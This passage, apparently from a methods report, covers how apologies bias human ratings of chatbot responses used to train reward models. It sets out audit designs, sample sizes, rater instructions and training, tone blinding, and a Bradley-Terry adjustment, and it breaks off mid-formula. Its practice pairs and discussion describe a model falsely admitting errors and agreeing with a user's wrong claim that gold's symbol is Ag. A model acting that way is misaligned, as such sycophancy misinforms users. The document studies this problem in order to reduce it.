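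Wu and Aji (2023) used a similar design to study length in *Style Over Substance*, which predates the paper of the same title by Zhou and colleagues. They had GPT-4 write 12 kinds of answer to 40 questions, combining different kinds of error with lengths of about 50 or 100 words. Crowd workers preferred long answers with several major factual errors to short correct ones. Even when the workers judged accuracy separately, they rated short answers with major errors almost as highly as short correct ones, though experts were better at telling the two apart.

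If raters can't tell right answers from wrong ones, a programme can't conclude much from finding that apologies have no effect on the raters' accuracy scores.

Each response should get separate scores for accuracy, helpfulness and tone, preferably from different people. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), an earlier dataset from the same series as *HelpSteer2-Preference*, scores for helpfulness and correctness had a correlation of 0.94. A halo effect may be part of the reason, as with complainants' judgments of fairness, though wrong answers are also usually unhelpful. The order of the questions also matters, and a rater who has just scored tone may carry that impression over to accuracy. Hosking and colleagues found that overall scores reflected specific errors more closely when the same people had checked for those errors first.

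The table shows what a halo effect might look like, with invented averages on a five-point scale.

| Score | Correct, neutral sentence | Correct, apology | Wrong, neutral sentence | Wrong, apology |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Accuracy | 4.3 | 4.3 | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| Helpfulness | 4.1 | 4.1 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Tone | 3.5 | 3.9 | 3.4 | 3.8 |

The apology raises tone scores by 0.4 for both correct and wrong answers, which is fair if the model had made a mistake. It also raises the accuracy scores of wrong answers by 0.3, which is a halo effect because the facts are the same. If it lowered the accuracy scores of correct answers, that would be just as much a bias.

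### An invented result, worked through

Suppose raters compare the apology with the neutral sentence and express a preference in 1,000 pairs, choosing the apology in 560 of them. If the choices are independent, the 95% interval runs from about 53% to 59%. In log-odds, the unit of the Bradley-Terry scores, the effect is:

$$\ln\frac{0.56}{0.44} \approx 0.24$$

Leaderboards often use Elo points, a scale from chess on which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. On this scale, the same effect is 400 × log<sub>10</sub>(0.56/0.44), or about 42 points, with an interval of roughly 20 to 64. A model would gain 42 points only if it always apologised and its rival never did. If it apologised in 30% of its responses and the rival in 10%, the gain would be about 8 points.

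Suppose a correct answer normally beats a wrong one 80% of the time, which is a lead of 1.39 in log-odds. If only the wrong answer has an apology, the lead shrinks to 1.39 − 0.24 = 1.15, and the correct answer wins about 76% of the time, or about 40 fewer wins in every 1,000 comparisons.

An apology may affect ratings less when the answers disagree on the facts, so the crossed design should measure that reduction directly.

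The measured preference also depends on how the programme counts ties. If raters had called another 667 pairs ties, ties would make up 40% of the total. Counting each tie as half a win for each side would then lower the preference for the apology from 56% to 53.6%. The programme should report both figures and the share of ties.

### How many comparisons to collect

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a standard formula for the number of independent choices needed to distinguish a preference from 50%. For a difference of δ, with a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the effect, it is:

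$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{4\delta^2}$$

To detect a 55% preference, where δ is 0.05, the programme needs about 780 choices. Detecting an effect half that size would take four times as many, so small checks are nearly useless for subtle preferences. In the human check in *Judging the Judges*, two people preferred formatted answers in 57% of 60 verdicts, but the 95% interval is roughly 44% to 70%, which includes 50%.

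If each rater makes several choices, those choices won't be independent. With m choices per rater and a correlation of ρ between choices by the same rater, the number of choices needed grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For 20 choices per rater and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.95, and the programme needs about 1,520 choices from 76 raters. Even a correlation of 0.05 means that raters' preferences for the apology vary with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points.

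Using more raters and collecting fewer choices from each reduces the total number of choices needed. With ten per rater, about 1,130 choices would be enough, and raters would have fewer chances to notice the test. If 40% of verdicts are ties, the programme has to show raters about 2,530 pairs to get 1,520 choices.

Lee recommends a pilot of 30 to 100 choices to estimate the effect before planning the full study. A pilot can show the share of ties and any confusing pairs, but it is too small to estimate a small effect precisely. With 50 choices, a result of 56% has a 95% confidence interval of about 42% to 70%. It is safer to plan the full study around the smallest effect that would matter.

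Detecting the difference between the 80% and 76% in the example takes about 1,680 independent choices in each condition. The crossed design needs less data if the programme instead compares pairs in which only the wrong answer apologises with pairs in which only the correct one does. The same apology effect would put the correct answer's share at 76% in the first group and 84% in the second, and detecting this larger gap takes about 420 choices in each.

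### How mistakes in the test show up

An apology also makes a response longer, and the added length can itself affect ratings. Suppose raters prefer the response with an apology to the plain one 59% of the time, and prefer the response with a neutral sentence to the plain one 53% of the time. In log-odds these are 0.36 and 0.12, so about a third of the apology's apparent effect comes from adding any sentence at all. Without the neutral version, the programme would have attributed the whole effect to the apology. Length can also make warmth appear to lower ratings. In a pilot test of coaching chatbots, *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) reports slightly lower ratings for naturalness when the chatbot was empathetic. The researchers attribute this partly to its longer replies and partly to its expressing empathy in every message, but the ratings don't show how much each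 contributed.

Some inserted apologies won't make sense. If nobody has complained and nothing has gone wrong, "I'm very sorry about that" will confuse raters, and they will mark it down for reasons that have little to do with apologies in real responses. The clearest sign of this problem is that inserting apologies and deleting existing ones both lower ratings. Before the test begins, someone who won't be rating the pairs should read the apologetic versions and discard any in which the apology doesn't fit.

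Raters who notice the test may start giving the answer they think the programme wants. Their preference for apologies would then change during the audit, perhaps from 58% in their first two test pairs to 51% in the rest. It could also fall this way if raters grew tired of apologies. But raters who have noticed the test are also likely to start calling almost every test pair a tie, while using ties as often as before in ordinary work. The programme can ask raters afterwards what they thought the test pairs were for.

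An average can hide opposite effects. The 56% in the invented example could come from 68% in replies to corrections and 44% in refusals, if the audit had equal numbers of each. Training on those choices would encourage apologies after corrections and discourage them in refusals.

Context can reverse a preference. Chatbot Arena's *Sentiment Control* reports that very negative responses beat neutral ones in 54% of its votes, probably because some users had asked the model to insult them. Another reason to report results for refusals separately is that *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that raters often disagree about them, even when both responses are refusals.

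To detect a 55% preference on each of four occasions, an audit needs a separate sample of about 1,520 choices for each. Testing three scores on each occasion also creates 12 chances of a false alarm. If the tests were independent and apologies had no effect, the chance of at least one significant result would be 46%. *evalci* applies a standard correction to all the comparisons, including those an analyst might be tempted to leave out.

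### When to leave the programme alone

Finding no effect isn't enough to justify doing nothing, because the audit may have been too small to detect one. Lee makes the same point about models that seem equally good. The programme should decide in advance how large an effect it can tolerate, then show that the true effect is probably smaller. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses this approach, called an equivalence test, to check whether a model's behaviour has changed. It also includes a null test on two samples from the same model, where there is no true difference. An apology audit could do the same with two equally dull neutral sentences, each of which should win about 50% of comparisons.

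Showing that an effect is small takes more data than finding a moderate one. If raters are indifferent, it takes about 2,380 independent choices to have an 80% chance of showing that their preference lies between 47% and 53%. With 20 choices per rater and the same correlation as before, the number rises to about 4,640.

A programme can reasonably do nothing if the audit meets four conditions:

1. Raters gave wrong answers clearly lower accuracy scores than correct ones, so the audit was able to detect a change in accuracy.
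2. The apology changed accuracy scores by less than 0.1 points on a five-point scale, for correct and wrong answers alike.
3. The correct answer's share of the choices fell by less than two percentage points when only the wrong answer had an apology.
4. Any remaining preference for apologies appeared only where the programme had decided that they should count, such as in tone scores after a real mistake.

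The whole interval around each estimate has to fall inside the limit. The limits are a matter of judgement, and a medical service might want stricter ones. The invented programme fails the second and third conditions, because the apology raised the accuracy scores of wrong answers by 0.3 and made correct answers lose four points. The programme would need no fix if the apology had only raised tone scores by 0.4 after real mistakes.

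The limit on raters' overall preference for apologies needs to be tighter when their ratings are used for training than when they are used to compare finished models. A 53% preference adds only 21 Elo points, even if one model always apologises and the other never does. But under the idealised training described earlier, with τ at 0.1, it would raise the share of responses with an apology from 10% to 27%. Ruling out such a small preference in advance would take many ratings, so it may be easier to count the apologies in the model's responses before and after training.

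## Instructing and calibrating raters

When an audit shows that apologies are affecting scores they shouldn't, a programme can rewrite its instructions or calibrate its raters by giving them practice and feedback on agreed examples until they apply a common standard. Little research on AI annotation bears directly on either remedy. Most of the evidence comes from studies of jurors, managers who appraise employees, and examiners who mark essays or observe medical students. It suggests that telling people to ignore something works less well than showing them how to score it.

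### What published guidelines ask raters to do

Dsouza and Kovatchev report that raters for InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, judged responses on 12 qualities, including toxicity and hallucination (made-up facts). They rated overall quality from 1 to 7, and the other judgments were binary. A rater who has to answer a separate question about made-up facts can record an error, such as a wrong closing time, even if the response was charming. But each rater still had to decide how much an apology should count toward the overall score.

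Raters for *PLLuM* (2025), a family of Polish language models, ranked four responses by correctness and helpfulness. Correctness covered factual accuracy, informativeness, and the absence of made-up facts or serious omissions. Helpfulness meant answering the prompt fully and usefully.

When raters judged whole conversations for PLLuM, they used secondary attributes to settle cases that correctness and helpfulness left unclear. If a rater uses politeness as one of these tie-breakers, an apology will decide the closest comparisons.

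Dsouza and Kovatchev deliberately left "quality" undefined for their 33 raters, to encourage a range of interpretations. The raters had an hour of training with examples of helpfulness, harmlessness and made-up facts. Two raters comparing the same pair of responses gave the same verdict (one response, the other, or no preference) 59% of the time. Instructions this loose leave raters free to apply their own views about apologies.

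OpenAI's 2025 limit of one apology per context was a rule for models' writing and did not cover how raters should score apologies. Organisers of a rating programme who want a scoring rule will probably have to write their own.

### Three ways to write the instruction

The simplest instruction is a short, general warning, such as "Ignore tone, and don't let an apology affect your rating." This makes no sense when raters are scoring tone. Raters also can't tell from it how to rate "I'm sorry, the time I gave you was wrong", which contains both an apology and useful information.

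A rule tied to cases is more specific, such as "If the model apologises for an answer that was correct, lower the accuracy score." Raters know what to do when such a case comes up, but the rule covers only the cases that somebody anticipated.

A programme can also ask raters for separate scores, with content, such as accuracy, scored before tone. Raters who value courtesy can then record it in the tone score. But they read the apology before they score anything, so it can still affect the accuracy score.

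Research on job appraisal gives little reason to rely on scale layout alone. Borman's *Format and Training Effects on Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors* (1979) compared five formats that had shown promise for reducing errors, and none was consistently the best. Changing the order of raters' tasks looks more promising, given what Hosking and colleagues found about checking for specific errors first.

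| Form of instruction | Main advantage | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General warning | Short and easy to remember | Gives no guidance on when an apology should count |
| Rule tied to cases | Tells raters exactly what to do | Misses cases that nobody foresaw |
| Separate scales, content first | Gives credit for courtesy its own place | Raters have read the apology before they score the content |

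I would combine the case rules with separate scales and leave out the general warning. This is a judgement based on research in other fields, because none of these experiments compared the three forms on apologies.

### Whether people can disregard what they have read

Courts depend on general warnings. If jurors hear inadmissible evidence, such as an illegally obtained confession, the judge usually tells them to disregard it. Appeal courts repeatedly accept this as enough protection for defendants, according to *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?*, even though jurors who hear such evidence are more likely to convict than jurors who hear the same case without it.

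*The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) combined 175 tests from 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence shifted verdicts toward the side it favoured. When the evidence had made a strong impression, an instruction to ignore it did not fully remove its influence, whether it favoured the defence or the prosecution. Instructions that gave no reason for ignoring the evidence were especially weak.

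The legal scholar Sklansky (2015), in *Evidentiary Instructions and the Jury as Other*, thinks lawyers have become too pessimistic about evidentiary instructions to juries. He argues that the instructions probably work, though imperfectly and better in some circumstances than in others. The two positions are compatible, because an instruction can remove most of an effect and still leave some.

A warning that only partly removes a bias may be good enough for a court but not for training a model. Suppose a warning cuts raters' preference for the apologetic copy of an answer from 56% to 53%. In the idealised training described earlier, the share of responses containing an apology would still rise from 10% to 27%, compared with 55% without the warning.

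Jurors may have more reason than raters to resist an instruction to ignore something. An illegally obtained confession can be true, so a juror who ignores it may have to acquit someone who seems guilty. A rater loses much less by ignoring "I'm sorry", because an apology is weak evidence of the answer's quality. But a judge instructs jurors about one piece of evidence, whereas a rater may have read the guidelines weeks ago and have to apply them hundreds of times.

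Warnings also failed in an experiment on hiring that Wexley, Sanders and Yukl published in 1973. People tend to judge a job applicant by comparison with the previous one, so an average applicant looks better after a poor one. Participants kept doing this after a lecture about it, and also when they had a fixed standard to compare applicants with. Only an intensive workshop clearly reduced the effect.

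An instruction can also backfire by drawing attention to the thing it forbids. Some legal researchers warn that jurors may give inadmissible evidence more weight after a judge mentions it. A rater who has just read a paragraph about apologies will probably notice the word "sorry" more for the rest of the shift, and may start marking down good responses that contain it.

### Biases that come from the instructions

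The examples in instructions can create new biases. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) studied 14 tests of language understanding with questions written by crowd workers. The examples in the workers' instructions often followed a recognisable pattern, and the workers wrote many more questions of the same kind. Models then did well partly by learning the pattern, and did worse on questions that departed from it.

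Those workers were writing questions, not rating responses, but raters could pick up a pattern in much the same way. The apologetic example of a refusal in Hosking and colleagues' guidelines could have had this effect. If every example in a set of guidelines shows an apologetic response losing, raters may learn to rate apologetic responses lower.

The examples should therefore include roughly equal numbers of apologies that do and don't deserve credit. The apologies should also vary in wording, so that raters don't learn to react only to "I'm sorry".

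### A model instruction

The instruction below is for raters who score accuracy, helpfulness and tone, and then choose between two responses or call a tie. The left-hand column is the full text for raters.

| Instruction | Reason for it |
| --- | --- |
| "Score accuracy first, then helpfulness, then tone." | Raters commit themselves on the content before anyone asks them about manners. |
| "For accuracy and helpfulness, give the score the response would get without the words 'I'm sorry'." | This gives raters something to do, which is easier than trying not to be influenced. It removes only the courtesy and leaves useful statements such as "the time I gave you was wrong". |
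| "If the response admits a mistake that the model didn't make, lower the accuracy score." | A false admission misinforms the user about the earlier answer. |
| "For tone, give credit for an apology after a real mistake or for sympathy with someone in distress. Give less if it is repeated or out of place." | Raters who value courtesy have a proper place to reward it, so they have less reason to add a point for it elsewhere. |
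| "If two responses are equally accurate and helpful, call a tie, unless only one of them gives an apology or sympathy that the situation calls for." | An apology that nobody needed can't break a tie. |
| "We ask for this because a model trained on your choices will learn to apologise whenever apologising wins, even when it has done nothing wrong." | The research on jurors suggests that people comply better when they know the reason. |

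The wording would need to change for other tasks. If the goal is to predict users' choices, raters should say what users would prefer. Raters who only compare pairs of responses can still say which is more accurate before saying which is better.

Even with clear instructions, raters have to judge whether a mistake was real and whether an apology fits. Experts agreed only moderately on the related question of whether a reply had changed its claim. Calibration is meant to help with such cases.

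### Frame-of-reference training, step by step

Psychologists who study job appraisal have tested several kinds of training for raters. Frame-of-reference training, which Bernardin and Buckley proposed in 1981, has the best record. Its aim is for all raters to share one idea of what good and bad performance look like on each scale. A session often takes about an hour and has four steps, applied here to AI responses:

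1. The trainer defines each scale and what belongs on it. Accuracy, for example, includes facts about the conversation, such as whether the model's first answer was wrong.
2. Raters see examples at each level, with a short explanation of each score. On a tone scale, a 1 might blame the user for the model's mistake, a 3 might just give the corrected time, and a 5 might briefly admit the mistake and apologise. For accuracy, every level should have one example with an apology and one without, so that raters see both get the same score.
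3. Raters score new examples on their own.
4. The trainer gives the agreed score for each example, explains it, and discusses any differences with the raters.

Practice and feedback may matter more than the explanations. One experiment tested the parts of this training separately and found that practice made ratings more accurate and feedback increased the benefit. The explanations made raters agree more with one another but did not further improve their accuracy. If time is short, the trainer should cut the explanations rather than the practice.

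In *Evaluating Frame-of-Reference Rater Training Effectiveness via Performance Schema Accuracy*, Gorman (2008) found that people who had frame-of-reference training organised their ideas about performance more as experts did. Those whose ideas were closest to the experts' gave more accurate ratings.

### How much the training helps

Woehr and Huffcutt's meta-analysis, *Rater training for performance appraisal* (1994), covered 29 studies of several kinds of training. Frame-of-reference training improved accuracy by an average of 0.83 standard deviations, compared with no training or a control session. An effect of that size would make the average trained rater more accurate than about 80% of untrained ones.

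Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012), in *Rater training revisited*, repeated the analysis with more than four times as many studies. The average effect was smaller, at 0.50, which would put the average trained rater ahead of about 69% of untrained ones. Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud (2019), in *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?*, report that Roch and colleagues suggested the two figures differ because of the number and size of the studies and how they measured accuracy. I trust the lower figure more because it comes from far more data.

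The size of the benefit depends on how accuracy is measured. Roch and colleagues found one of the largest gains in Borman's differential accuracy, which measures how closely a rater's scores rise and fall with the experts' scores. A rater who scores everyone one point too high can still do well on it. This kind of accuracy is more useful for pairwise comparisons, where only the order of the responses matters.

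Results from medical education are much weaker. *Rater Training in Medical Education* (Vergis, Leung and Roberston, 2020) reviewed 14 studies of doctors who assess trainees, and only four found a benefit from training. Many of the studies were small and could have missed a moderate effect. *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations* (Thampy, Callanan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies of clinical examiners. Calibration in these studies mostly used the frame-of-reference approach. Some studies found modest improvements, others found hardly any change, and in some the examiners just became stricter.

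When training helped, the benefits were clearest for borderline performances. This is mildly encouraging, because apologies are most likely to matter when two responses are close in quality. But a programme that gives its raters a single hour of training shouldn't count on an improvement of half a standard deviation.

### Why warning raters about errors can backfire

An older method, rater error training, teaches people to recognise common mistakes, including the halo effect and leniency (scoring everyone too high). Critics hold that it reduces halo but makes ratings less accurate. If they are right, explaining the halo effect to raters and asking them to watch for it when a response apologises could also make their ratings less accurate.

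The clearest support for this is a 1980 experiment by Bernardin and Pence, which Raczynski (2014) describes in a dissertation on training people to mark essays. They divided 72 students into three groups, which had error training, an early form of frame-of-reference training, or no training, and then asked all the students to rate two instructors. The students with error training showed less halo and leniency, but their ratings were less accurate than those of either other group. One weakness is that Bernardin and Pence measured accuracy against the ratings of another group, whose credentials they did not explain.

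Other experiments found less harm. In Borman's, training reduced halo and left accuracy about the same. Pulakos's *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs* (1983) also reports that error training reduced halo without affecting accuracy. But people who had both error training and accuracy training, which is similar to frame-of-reference training, were less accurate than people who had only accuracy training. Raczynski's summary of an article Pulakos published the next year reports a worse result, with the group that had only error training last of four, behind the group with no training.

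Error training seems to reduce halo, but there is little sign that it improves accuracy. Whether it does harm probably depends on what it teaches. Raters can learn from it that scores should be lower and more spread out, regardless of the performance. Suppose experts would give an excellent response 5 each for accuracy, helpfulness and tone. A rater who has learned to distrust identical scores might give it 5, 4 and 3, which looks more discerning but is less accurate. Similarly, a rater warned about apologies could take a point off a correct answer because it opens with "I'm sorry".

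Raters can also know about a bias without avoiding it. Rosales Sánchez and colleagues divided 85 students into groups that received different training or none. Groups that had error training knew more about biases afterwards, but the group that received every kind of training came closest to the experts' ratings of an employee's main tasks. The groups had only 15 to 19 students each, so this is weak evidence. Even so, a programme shouldn't treat a good score on a quiz about the halo effect as proof that a rater is free of it.

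Rater training also shouldn't be judged by whether scores for tone and accuracy become less alike. *Rater Errors and Rating Accuracy*, a meta-analysis of 10 studies with 1,096 participants, found an average correlation of 0.05 between rating accuracy and measures of rater error such as leniency and halo (similar scores across different qualities). Good responses are often good in several ways, so similar scores may be correct. The audit described earlier avoids this problem because only the apology varies.

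### Five practice pairs

Practice pairs need answers that the programme can defend. Raczynski's essay project had four experts score about 175 essays independently and kept only those on which at least three agreed. All four agreed on most of the training examples, but a few had one dissenter, to show raters what borderline cases between two scores look like.

The same procedure would suit the judgements about tone in these five pairs. Someone should check the facts to judge accuracy, because four experts can all be wrong about a detail such as a closing time.

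| Situation | Response A | Response B | Agreed answer | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model said a museum closes at four. It closes at five, and the user has pointed out the mistake. | "I'm so sorry about that! It closes at six." | "It closes at five." | B | Only B is correct. A can score higher for tone but not for accuracy or helpfulness. |
| The same mistake. | "The time I gave you was wrong. It closes at five." | "I'm sorry, the time I gave you was wrong. It closes at five." | B, narrowly | The content is the same, so accuracy and helpfulness are equal. The apology follows a real mistake and earns a little credit for tone. |
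| A user asks for the boiling point of water at sea level. Nothing has gone wrong. | "I'm sorry for any confusion. It's 100°C." | "It's 100°C." | Tie | Both answers are right. The apology is out of place, so A scores lower for tone, but that doesn't decide the comparison. |
| The model correctly said that the symbol for gold is Au. The user insists that it is Ag. | "It's Au. Ag is the symbol for silver." | "You're right, I apologise for my error. The symbol for gold is Au." | A | B admits an error that the model didn't make and tells the user that a false claim is right. |
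| A user whose mother has just died asks how long they have to register the death in England. | "I'm so sorry about your mother. You normally have five days." | "You normally have five days." | A | The information is the same, and sympathy suits the situation. |

Across five comparisons, the response with an apology or words of sympathy wins twice, loses twice and ties once, so raters can't do well by always favouring it or always marking it down. It appears as both A and B, so they can't infer the answer from its position either.

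When giving feedback, the trainer should ask raters for their scores on each scale as well as their choice. A rater who picks B in the first pair but gives A a 3 for accuracy because "at least it apologised" has chosen correctly and still shows a halo effect. If raters in a programme score many refusals, the trainer should add pairs in which an apology comes before partial help or harmful content.

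### How raters can agree and still be wrong

Programmes often judge calibration by whether raters agree more afterwards. Agreement is easy to measure, but it also rises when everyone adopts the same bias. Suppose raters compare a correct answer with a wrong one, and the apology is in the correct answer half the time. Before calibration, each rater picks the correct answer 75% of the time, whichever one contains the apology. During calibration, the trainer unwittingly teaches them to value apologies. They now pick the apologetic answer 90% of the time, so they pick the correct answer only 50% of the time.

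| | Before | After |
| --- | ---: | ---: |
| Correct choices when the correct answer apologises | 75% | 90% |
| Correct choices when the wrong answer apologises | 75% | 10% |
| Correct choices overall | 75% | 50% |
| Chance that two raters agree | 62.5% | 82% |

Two raters agree when both choose correctly or both choose wrongly, so the chance of agreement is 0.75² + 0.25² before the session and 0.9² + 0.1² after it. Cohen's kappa would rise from 0.25 to 0.64. That increase would make the session look successful, even though the raters would now do no better than chance.

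The figures are invented, but research on AI annotation gives some reason for concern. Dsouza and Kovatchev found that language models tended to agree with one another more than human raters did, and suggest that this may reflect shared bias and a lack of diversity. They also note that kappa can't show what raters disagree about. Their raters agreed with each other about as much when scoring responses singly as when comparing them in pairs, but the two methods led to different verdicts on many of the same responses.

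Group discussion can spread a bias if a confident person speaks first and the others follow, so raters should write down their scores before discussing a pair of responses. Raters could also train alone. Raczynski describes research by Wolfe and McVay in which essay markers who trained online at their own pace were more accurate than those who trained in a group, though the researchers did not randomly assign markers to the two methods. In a smaller comparison, group training reduced the halo effect more.

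### How long training lasts

There isn't much evidence on how quickly the effects of training fade. In a 1975 experiment by Latham, Wexley and Pursell, a workshop on rating errors that used videos, practice and discussion still had an effect six months later. But they tested whether raters avoided particular errors, and did not compare the ratings with experts' scores. In the strongest trial that Vergis and colleagues reviewed, doctors who attended a four-day workshop still agreed with one another more than untrained doctors did eight months later.

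Shorter training has a weaker record. In a 1980 study that Thampy and colleagues include, 18 examiners rated the same videos before training and again two months afterwards. Even those with two and a half hours of training showed no significant improvement in agreement. Nobody tested them right after the session, so any benefit may have faded or never existed.

AI raters could lose the benefit faster than any of these groups. They may rate hundreds of responses a week, usually without learning whether their scores were right, so old habits have many chances to return. Testing them every month is safer than assuming that training lasts for any fixed time.

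### Checking with pairs raters haven't seen

Raters may remember that the answer about gold was A without learning the rule behind it. The test therefore needs new pairs on other subjects, with different wording, such as "My apologies" or "That was my mistake". In Raczynski's project, test essays were chosen the same way as the training examples, and all 62 markers scored the same 50 test essays immediately after training.

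Fifty pairs give only a rough estimate of one rater's accuracy. If a rater gets 80% right, the 95% interval is about 11 percentage points either way. Regular checks during ordinary work give a more precise estimate as they accumulate. On an earlier project, each of the Georgia markers had scored at least 480 check essays, which would narrow the interval to about four points either way. Even with that experience and regular checks, they matched the experts' score exactly only about 65% of the time.

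An improvement between the first test and the second doesn't prove that the training worked. In the study by Rosales Sánchez and colleagues, people became more accurate observers each time they took the test, whatever training they had received. A fair comparison needs a second group of raters who do the same amount of practice on pairs without apologies. If both groups improve equally, the improvement came from practice rather than from the material on apologies. The audit can then show whether any improvement carries over to ordinary work, where raters aren't expecting a test.

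The results should also show raters' accuracy separately for cases where the right answer apologises and cases where the wrong one does. Someone who scores 75% in the first case and 95% in the second has learned to distrust apologies, and needs more practice with examples where an apology is deserved.

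## Hiding tone from raters and adjusting for it afterwards

Even trained raters read the apology before they score the answer. If apologies still affect their scores too much after training, a programme can remove or neutralise apologies and other emotional wording before raters see a response, which is called tone blinding. It can also show raters the full response and later subtract the apology's estimated effect from the scores.

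### Four ways to blind raters

A programme can delete the apology, rewrite the response in neutral wording, show only its factual claims, or have one group rate the content and another the full response. The table applies these methods to an invented response from a chatbot asked to add up April's spending.

| Method | What raters see |
| --- | --- |
| No blinding | "I'm so sorry, I misread your spreadsheet earlier, so the March total I gave you is wrong. April comes to £412." |
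| Deletion | "I misread your spreadsheet earlier, so the March total I gave you is wrong. April comes to £412." |
| Neutral rewrite | "The earlier March total is wrong because of a misreading of the spreadsheet. The April total is £412." |
| Claims only | "1. The earlier March total is wrong. 2. The April total is £412." |
| Two groups | One group sees any of the three stripped versions and rates content. The other sees the original and rates tone or overall preference. |

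Deletion is the easiest method, because software can find most apologies by searching for a few words such as "sorry" and "apologise". It also changes the response least. But it leaves other soothing phrases in place, such as "I completely understand how frustrating this must be", and it removes information when the apology contains it, as in "Sorry for giving you the wrong March total". It suits short, rote apologies at the start of a plain answer.

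A neutral rewrite removes the soothing phrases too. A language model can write it with little effort, so most of the work is checking the result. Both responses in a pair should go through the same model, since rewriting also tidies spelling and layout.

Rewriting distorts responses more than deletion does. If one response was clearer than the other, the rewrite narrows the gap, even though clarity is part of quality. It can also turn "April probably comes to £412" into "April comes to £412". Hosking and colleagues found that raters miss far more errors in assertive answers, so a rewrite that removes every hedge could make accuracy ratings worse. Rewriting suits long factual or technical answers whose tone varies throughout.

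Showing raters only a list of a response's claims hides more of the original than the other methods do. It also takes the most work, because someone has to decide what counts as a claim. Raters can't tell from the list whether the original was well organised or even readable. The method works for scoring accuracy and little else, since a condolence or a short story loses most of its value when reduced to its claims.

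Using two groups roughly doubles the cost of rating, and whichever stripped version the content group sees still distorts its ratings. But this method lets courtesy earn credit. The programme has to combine the two sets of scores, perhaps giving content 80% of the weight and tone 20%. This method suits programmes that want a model to be both correct and considerate.

### How deletion can hide an admission

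A crude filter might remove every sentence that contains "sorry". The response about the spreadsheet would then read "April comes to £412", with nothing about March.

A second response might give the same figure for April without ever mentioning the March total. With the first response's admission of error hidden, raters see two identical texts and call a tie. But only a user who received the first response would know to stop relying on the March total. Training on that tie would not reward the model for admitting the error.

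Deletion can also make a bad response look better. Suppose the April total was right the first time, the user objected, and the model replied, "You're right, I apologise for my mistake. April comes to £412." Without its first sentence, this is a good answer, and raters can't mark down the false admission because they never see it.

An editor should remove only the words of regret and leave every statement about what happened. To tell them apart, the editor can ask whether the user would do anything differently after reading the words. For example, the editor can delete "I'm so sorry" but should keep "the March total I gave you is wrong", because the user might correct a budget after reading it.

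### Blinded assessment in other fields

The best evidence for blinding comes from medicine. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson et al., 2012) covers 21 trials in which some assessors knew which treatment patients had received and others judged the same outcomes without knowing. On average, assessors who knew the treatment exaggerated the odds ratio for its effect by 36%. The two-group method allows a similar comparison if some people in the second group also score accuracy.

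Hiding a treatment label from an assessor removes nothing the assessor has to judge, because the label is separate from the patient's condition. Similarly, a screen at an orchestra audition hides the player without changing the music, though other clues can still get through. *Orchestrating Impartiality* (Goldin and Rouse, 2000) mentions orchestras that laid carpet so that footsteps would not reveal whether the player was a woman.

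An apology is part of the text, so hiding it from raters means changing the text they judge. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) faced this problem in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, which compared research ideas from people and from a language model. They gave all the writers the same template, then had a language model convert every proposal to one writing and formatting style. The 79 expert reviewers saw only the converted versions.

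In a small test, experts who tried to tell the converted human ideas from the AI ideas were right 50% of the time, the same as guessing. Si also checked by hand that each human proposal had kept its content. The experiment shows that neutral rewriting is practical for a study with nearly 300 reviews. It doesn't show how much style would have changed the scores, because no reviewer rated the original wording.

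Experts can often recognise an author's style. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026), four expert reviewers judged whether people or AI had written 32 research proposals. They were right about 79% of the AI proposals and 72% of the human ones. Two AI reviewers, Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT Pro 5.5, identified all of them correctly. Automated judges may therefore pick up traces of tone that people miss, so a programme that uses them should test separately whether its blinding works on them.

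### Can raters guess, and did the facts change?

To check whether blinding works, a programme can ask people to guess which stripped responses originally had an apology. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) included a similar check in its review of 192 research documents. Reviewers marked each document as a real paper, AI-generated or unclear. Half were real papers and half were AI-generated, so nobody could do well by always giving the same answer.

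The programme can run this test on the minimal pairs from the audit. It would put the apologetic version and the version with a neutral sentence through the same blinding process, then ask which is which. The only clues left would be those the process failed to remove. Ordinary responses are unsuitable because apologies often follow mistakes. Anyone who reads "The earlier March total is wrong" will suspect that an apology came with it, even if the rewrite removed every trace of tone.

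If blinding works, people guessing the hidden tone should be right about half the time. With 400 independent guesses, chance alone will usually produce a result between 45% and 55%. With only 40, the range is about 35% to 65%, so a small test could easily fail to show that people can still detect the tone.

The other check is whether stripping the tone changed the facts. Someone who won't rate the responses should compare the original with the stripped version, especially the numbers, negations, hedges and admissions of error. At one minute each, checking 10,000 responses would take about 167 hours, while a random sample of 300 would take five. If the facts changed in none of the 300, the true error rate is probably below 1%. If they changed in six, it is probably between about 1% and 4%, which may be too high for a programme trying to correct a small bias.

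A language model can help with this comparison but shouldn't do it alone. Zhong and colleagues had an automated judge decide whether pairs of research summaries matched on certain points, then compared its answers with the majority view of three people. On 40 pairs, it agreed with the majority 87.5% of the time about the problem and the proposed approach, but only 70% of the time about the motivation.

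### What the reward model sees

If the programme hides apologies from raters but trains the reward model on the original responses, labelled with the raters' choices, the model may still learn to reward or penalise apologies.

The programme could instead train the reward model on the stripped versions. These ratings would then give the reward model no examples of apologies, so its scores for apologetic responses could be unpredictable. It is safer to train on the original responses and then test the reward model on minimal pairs. If it still favours or penalises apologies, retraining on counterfactual pairs may help.

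### Adding the apology to the Bradley-Terry model

Adjustment leaves the responses alone. It adds a term to the Bradley-Terry model for whether one response has an apology and the other doesn't:

$$\ln\frac{P(A \text{ beats } B)}{1 - P(A \text{ beats } B)} = r_A - r_B + \gamma\,(a_A - a_B)$$

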